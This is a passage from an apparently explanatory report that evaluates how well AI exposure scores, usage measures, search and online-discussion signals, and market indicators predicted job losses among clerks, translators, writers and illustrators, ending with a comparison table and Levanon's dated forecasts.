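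If exposure predicted job losses, employment in high-scoring occupations should have grown more slowly. The correlation between exposure and growth would then be clearly negative. Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, it was +0.28 for the Felten score and +0.05 for the Eloundou score. Managers and lawyers, whom the Felten score rates as highly exposed, kept growing, while clerks and designers declined:

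| Occupation or group | Annual growth, 2015–2019 | Annual growth, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |

Levanon considers graphic designers and translators the clearest cases of displacement by generative AI, because the technology does their main tasks and there was no other obvious cause at the time. However, the data exclude freelancers, so a designer who leaves a staff job to freelance counts as a lost job.

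With only 29 groups, the results are imprecise. If the groups were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to +0.59 for the Felten score and from −0.32 to +0.41 for the Eloundou score. The Eloundou score could therefore predict losses moderately well without this test detecting it. The analysis also covers only about 46% of employment, and its figures for 2023–2025 contain little information from 2025, because the survey pools three years of responses.

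Averages across all ages can also hide losses. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) divided occupations by their Eloundou score and found an employment gap among young American workers. This is the score's best result outside freelance platforms, although differences in education may explain part of the gap. Workers in the same occupation have different outcomes even though they share a score. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reports a gap between the sexes that comes largely from workers without a bachelor's degree.

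An index that ranks occupations badly can also make AI look harmless. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found little evidence of job losses in the occupations that the Felten index rates as most exposed to AI. Levanon argues that such a result may reflect flaws in the index more than the effects of AI. Using several indexes doesn't fully solve the problem. EIG (2025), a report from an American think tank, cites consistent results across five indexes as support for its findings, but indexes built from similar lists of tasks and abilities can share the same errors.

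Levanon explains the pattern by codifiability, meaning how completely a job can be reduced to a process that someone can specify and check. A records clerk has little left to do once software handles the codifiable tasks, while a manager still has to persuade people and take responsibility for decisions. This explains why translation is vulnerable even though it takes skill. But Levanon proposed it after seeing which occupations had shrunk, so the same data can't test it. Secretarial work seems highly codifiable, yet the occupation went from shrinking to growing. Levanon suggests that earlier software had already taken over secretaries' routine tasks, but concedes that this explanation came after the fact.

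### Scores based on actual AI use

Newer measures are based on what people use AI for. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes Anthropic's measure, which matches work-related requests to the company's chatbot, Claude, with the tasks in O\*NET. It counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up, and gives more weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude than to those they do with its help. Microsoft has a similar measure based on its Copilot assistant.

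These usage records avoid guesswork about what AI can do, but they don't show who is using it. A shop owner who asks Claude for a product description may be replacing a copywriter, while a copywriter who makes the same request may be getting more work done. Both requests count toward copywriting's exposure to AI. Anthropic gives more weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude, but this doesn't separate the two cases, since either person could hand over the whole description.

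So far, these measures have predicted few job losses. When Anthropic tested its measure in March 2026, it found limited evidence that AI had affected employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found slower real wage growth in those where people used Claude more, but no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, though their findings on employment agree.

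Actual use can also predict job losses less well than potential use. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, several clerical occupations rank low on current use but high on potential exposure. Clerical employment fell most in Levanon's data. Companies may be replacing clerks with accounting software and customer portals, which do not appear in chatbot records.

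In August 2026, BLS combined three theoretical scores and two measures of use into four categories. It warns that the categories do not forecast employment and that most of its sources leave out image and video generation. The categories came four years too late for illustrators, and because of that omission they may still not describe illustrators' situation well.

Exposure scores might predict job losses better if combined with more information about demand. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* calls exposure alone "too blunt" and also considers whether the work needs a person and how much more of it customers buy when it gets cheaper. This matches the economics of displacement better than a single score does. But OpenAI checked the framework against ChatGPT use, so we don't yet know whether it predicts job losses.

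### Average exposure and concentrated exposure

A job's average exposure to AI doesn't show whether AI can do part of every task or all of a few tasks. Suppose two employees each have ten tasks that take equal time. AI can do 30% of each task in the first job, and all of three tasks but none of the other seven in the second. Both jobs have an average exposure of 30%, but the second employee can drop the three tasks and spend the time on the rest, which may make that employee more valuable.

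Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), using résumés and job adverts from 2010 to 2023. They used the résumés of employees who build AI systems to find out what each company used AI for, then measured how closely those uses matched the tasks in its other jobs. When average exposure was one standard deviation higher, an occupation's share of a company's jobs fell by about 14.5% over the next five years. When exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated, the share rose by about 7.5%. An occupation one standard deviation above average on both measures would lose about 8% of its share (0.855 × 1.075 = 0.919).

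Companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. To address this, Hampole and colleagues compared companies that had usually hired from different universities. When a company's usual universities began producing more AI graduates, it could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons that had little to do with its demand for other workers.

This is the most careful test of an occupation-level sign, because exposure comes before the change in employment and the researchers derived the two measures from a model. But exposure explained only about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed. The data also largely predate generative AI and provide little evidence about creative work in particular.

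The distinction still helps explain why freelancers lost work sooner than employees. When a freelance job consists of a single task, the freelancer can't shift the time saved to other tasks in that job, as an employee can when AI affects only some of their tasks. An exposure score for all copywriters treats freelancers and staff as equally exposed.

### Search interest and online discussion

Searches for ChatGPT could reveal what clients plan to use it for. Demirci and colleagues compared weekly job posts on a freelance platform with Google's index of search volume for phrases that combine "ChatGPT" with a kind of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". After allowing for each category's usual level and for changes that affected all categories in the same week, they found about 8% fewer posts when search interest was one standard deviation higher.

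Searches for ChatGPT together with a type of work grew most for writing, followed by software and web development, then engineering. Job posts fell in the same order, by 30%, 21% and 10% relative to manual-intensive work such as video editing. People hardly ever searched for ChatGPT together with manual-intensive work.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The index was close to zero for all the manual-intensive categories and jumped for the others after ChatGPT's release, so much of the 8% may just restate the difference in posts between the two groups. The analysis also covers only a few broad categories and leaves out translation, because Google Translate had already affected it.

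The researchers measured searches and posts in the same weeks, so the index tracked the losses as they happened but did not forecast them. A freelancer who has just lost a client might also search for "ChatGPT writing". A forecast would have to use one month's searches to predict posts in a later month.

Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, tested whether discussion of language models on Reddit and in the news could predict changes in the job market. Their data cover 13 occupational groups from June 2022 to June 2024. They used Granger causality tests to check whether adding past discussion improved a prediction of, say, job adverts that already used past adverts. For arts and media, discussion helped predict net hiring one to three months ahead and job adverts about seven months ahead. Reddit discussion also improved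 the one-month forecast of arts adverts for months outside the data used to fit the models.

A result of this kind shows only that discussion helps predict later outcomes, not whether more discussion means more jobs or fewer. The number of tests is also a problem, because thirteen groups, two sources, four outcomes and seven possible delays make 728 combinations, of which about 36 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. A model with seven months of past values for both discussion and adverts also has 15 coefficients to estimate from about two years of monthly data. Online discussion is a promising early sign, but there is still little evidence that it predicts changes in creative work.

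### Signs inside creative markets

Clients state the expected length of a freelance job when they post it. The first year's losses were heaviest in the shortest jobs, so length would have been a useful early warning, but no one had published a prediction based on it.

On Pixiv, human artists also lost more attention in franchises where AI pictures made up a larger share of new works. Kim and colleagues measured that share over the same months as the loss. An artist could have watched the share grow from week to week, but nobody has tested whether the first few weeks predicted losses in later months, or whether lost bookmarks led to lost commissions.

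Falling prices were an inconsistent early sign of lost work. American translators' median income fell before their share of employment did, but prices on a freelance platform barely moved when translators there lost work to Google's neural upgrade. On a stock image site with fixed prices, this sign can't appear.

The number of newcomers is even harder to interpret, because a fall can be a bad sign for payroll jobs, while a rise can be a bad sign in a market that anyone can enter. American companies hired fewer young people in exposed occupations, but newcomers with AI tools joined Pixiv and Amazon's book market in large numbers. Anyone who chooses which direction counts after seeing the result can make this sign fit almost any outcome.

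One advantage of using clients' AI spending as a sign is that it shows they are paying for an alternative. At the firms that Stevens studied, AI spending rose as spending on freelance platforms fell. But both changed over the same period, and the records don't show what work the firms had bought from freelancers, so they can't be used to distinguish the risk to an illustrator from the risk to a software developer.

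### The signs compared

| Sign | When available | What it predicted | What happened | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's ratings | 2013 | Low risk for writers and illustrators, moderate for translators | All three lost work; clerks did too, as predicted | Fair: published long before, but for whole occupations |
| Exposure based on abilities | 2021; language version March 2023 | High exposure for managers, lawyers and teachers | Managers and lawyers grew; designers and clerks declined | Moderate: independent data, but only 29 groups |
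| Exposure based on tasks | March 2023 | High exposure for translation and writing, low for design | Right for translation and blogs; wrong for design and fiction | Moderate: several data sets, with mixed results |
| Observed AI use | 2025–2026 | More change where people use AI more | No clear effect on employment | Weak so far: too recent |
| Average and concentration of exposure | Calculated later from 2010–2023 records | Average exposure cuts jobs; concentration offsets it | Both effects appeared | Strong for earlier AI; untested on creative work |
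| Search interest in ChatGPT | From December 2022 | Largest losses in writing, then software | Same order | Weak as a forecast: same weeks, few categories |
| Online discussion | Monthly, from 2021 | Changes in hiring within 1–7 months | Some forecasts improved | Weak: many tests, short period |
| Short expected length | When a client posts a job | More losses in short jobs | Largest relative fall in jobs of up to three weeks | Moderate: one platform, no prediction in advance |
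| AI's share of new works | From October 2022 on Pixiv | More losses in crowded subjects | Less attention for human artists there | Moderate for attention; untested for pay |
| Falling prices | Continuously, where prices vary | Later job losses | Appeared before losses among employed translators, but not freelancers | Weak: two cases that disagree |
| Fewer new entrants | Continuously | Later losses for experienced workers | Fewer young hires, but more newcomers in open markets | Weak: direction unclear |
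| Clients' AI spending | Quarterly | Less spending on freelancers | Both changed together | Weak: no breakdown by type of work |

### Who loses and how soon

The better signs of who will lose work describe a specific piece of work, such as a short blog post or a translation between two common languages, because clients decide piece by piece what to replace with AI. Occupation-wide scores average that work with fiction, interviews and other tasks that AI affects less. Those scores may still help a government decide which occupations to monitor, but a blog writer learns more from the kinds of jobs they are hired to do.

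Hardly any of the signs predict when work will be lost. Exposure scores include no dates, and Frey and Osborne's range of a decade or two is too wide to plan around. No one can observe an occupation's inflection point in advance. Researchers have tested only one sign, online discussion, specifically for timing. It gives a few months' notice of a change but doesn't indicate whether the change will be good or bad.

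Contract type may better predict when workers lose work. After neural machine translation arrived in 2016, freelance translators lost work years before employed ones did, and contract type was easy to observe at the time. But this pattern was identified in hindsight and in only one occupation, so it needs to be tested in others.

A fair comparison of the signs would require recording all of them now, before the next losses, and then following the same freelancers and employees for several years. Levanon has done part of this by publishing dated predictions. Employment of claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators was still growing or roughly flat in the 2023–2025 data, and Levanon expects all three to start shrinking by about 2029. This is the first real test of codifiability as an early sign, and it will have failed if employment in these occupations keeps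 growing.
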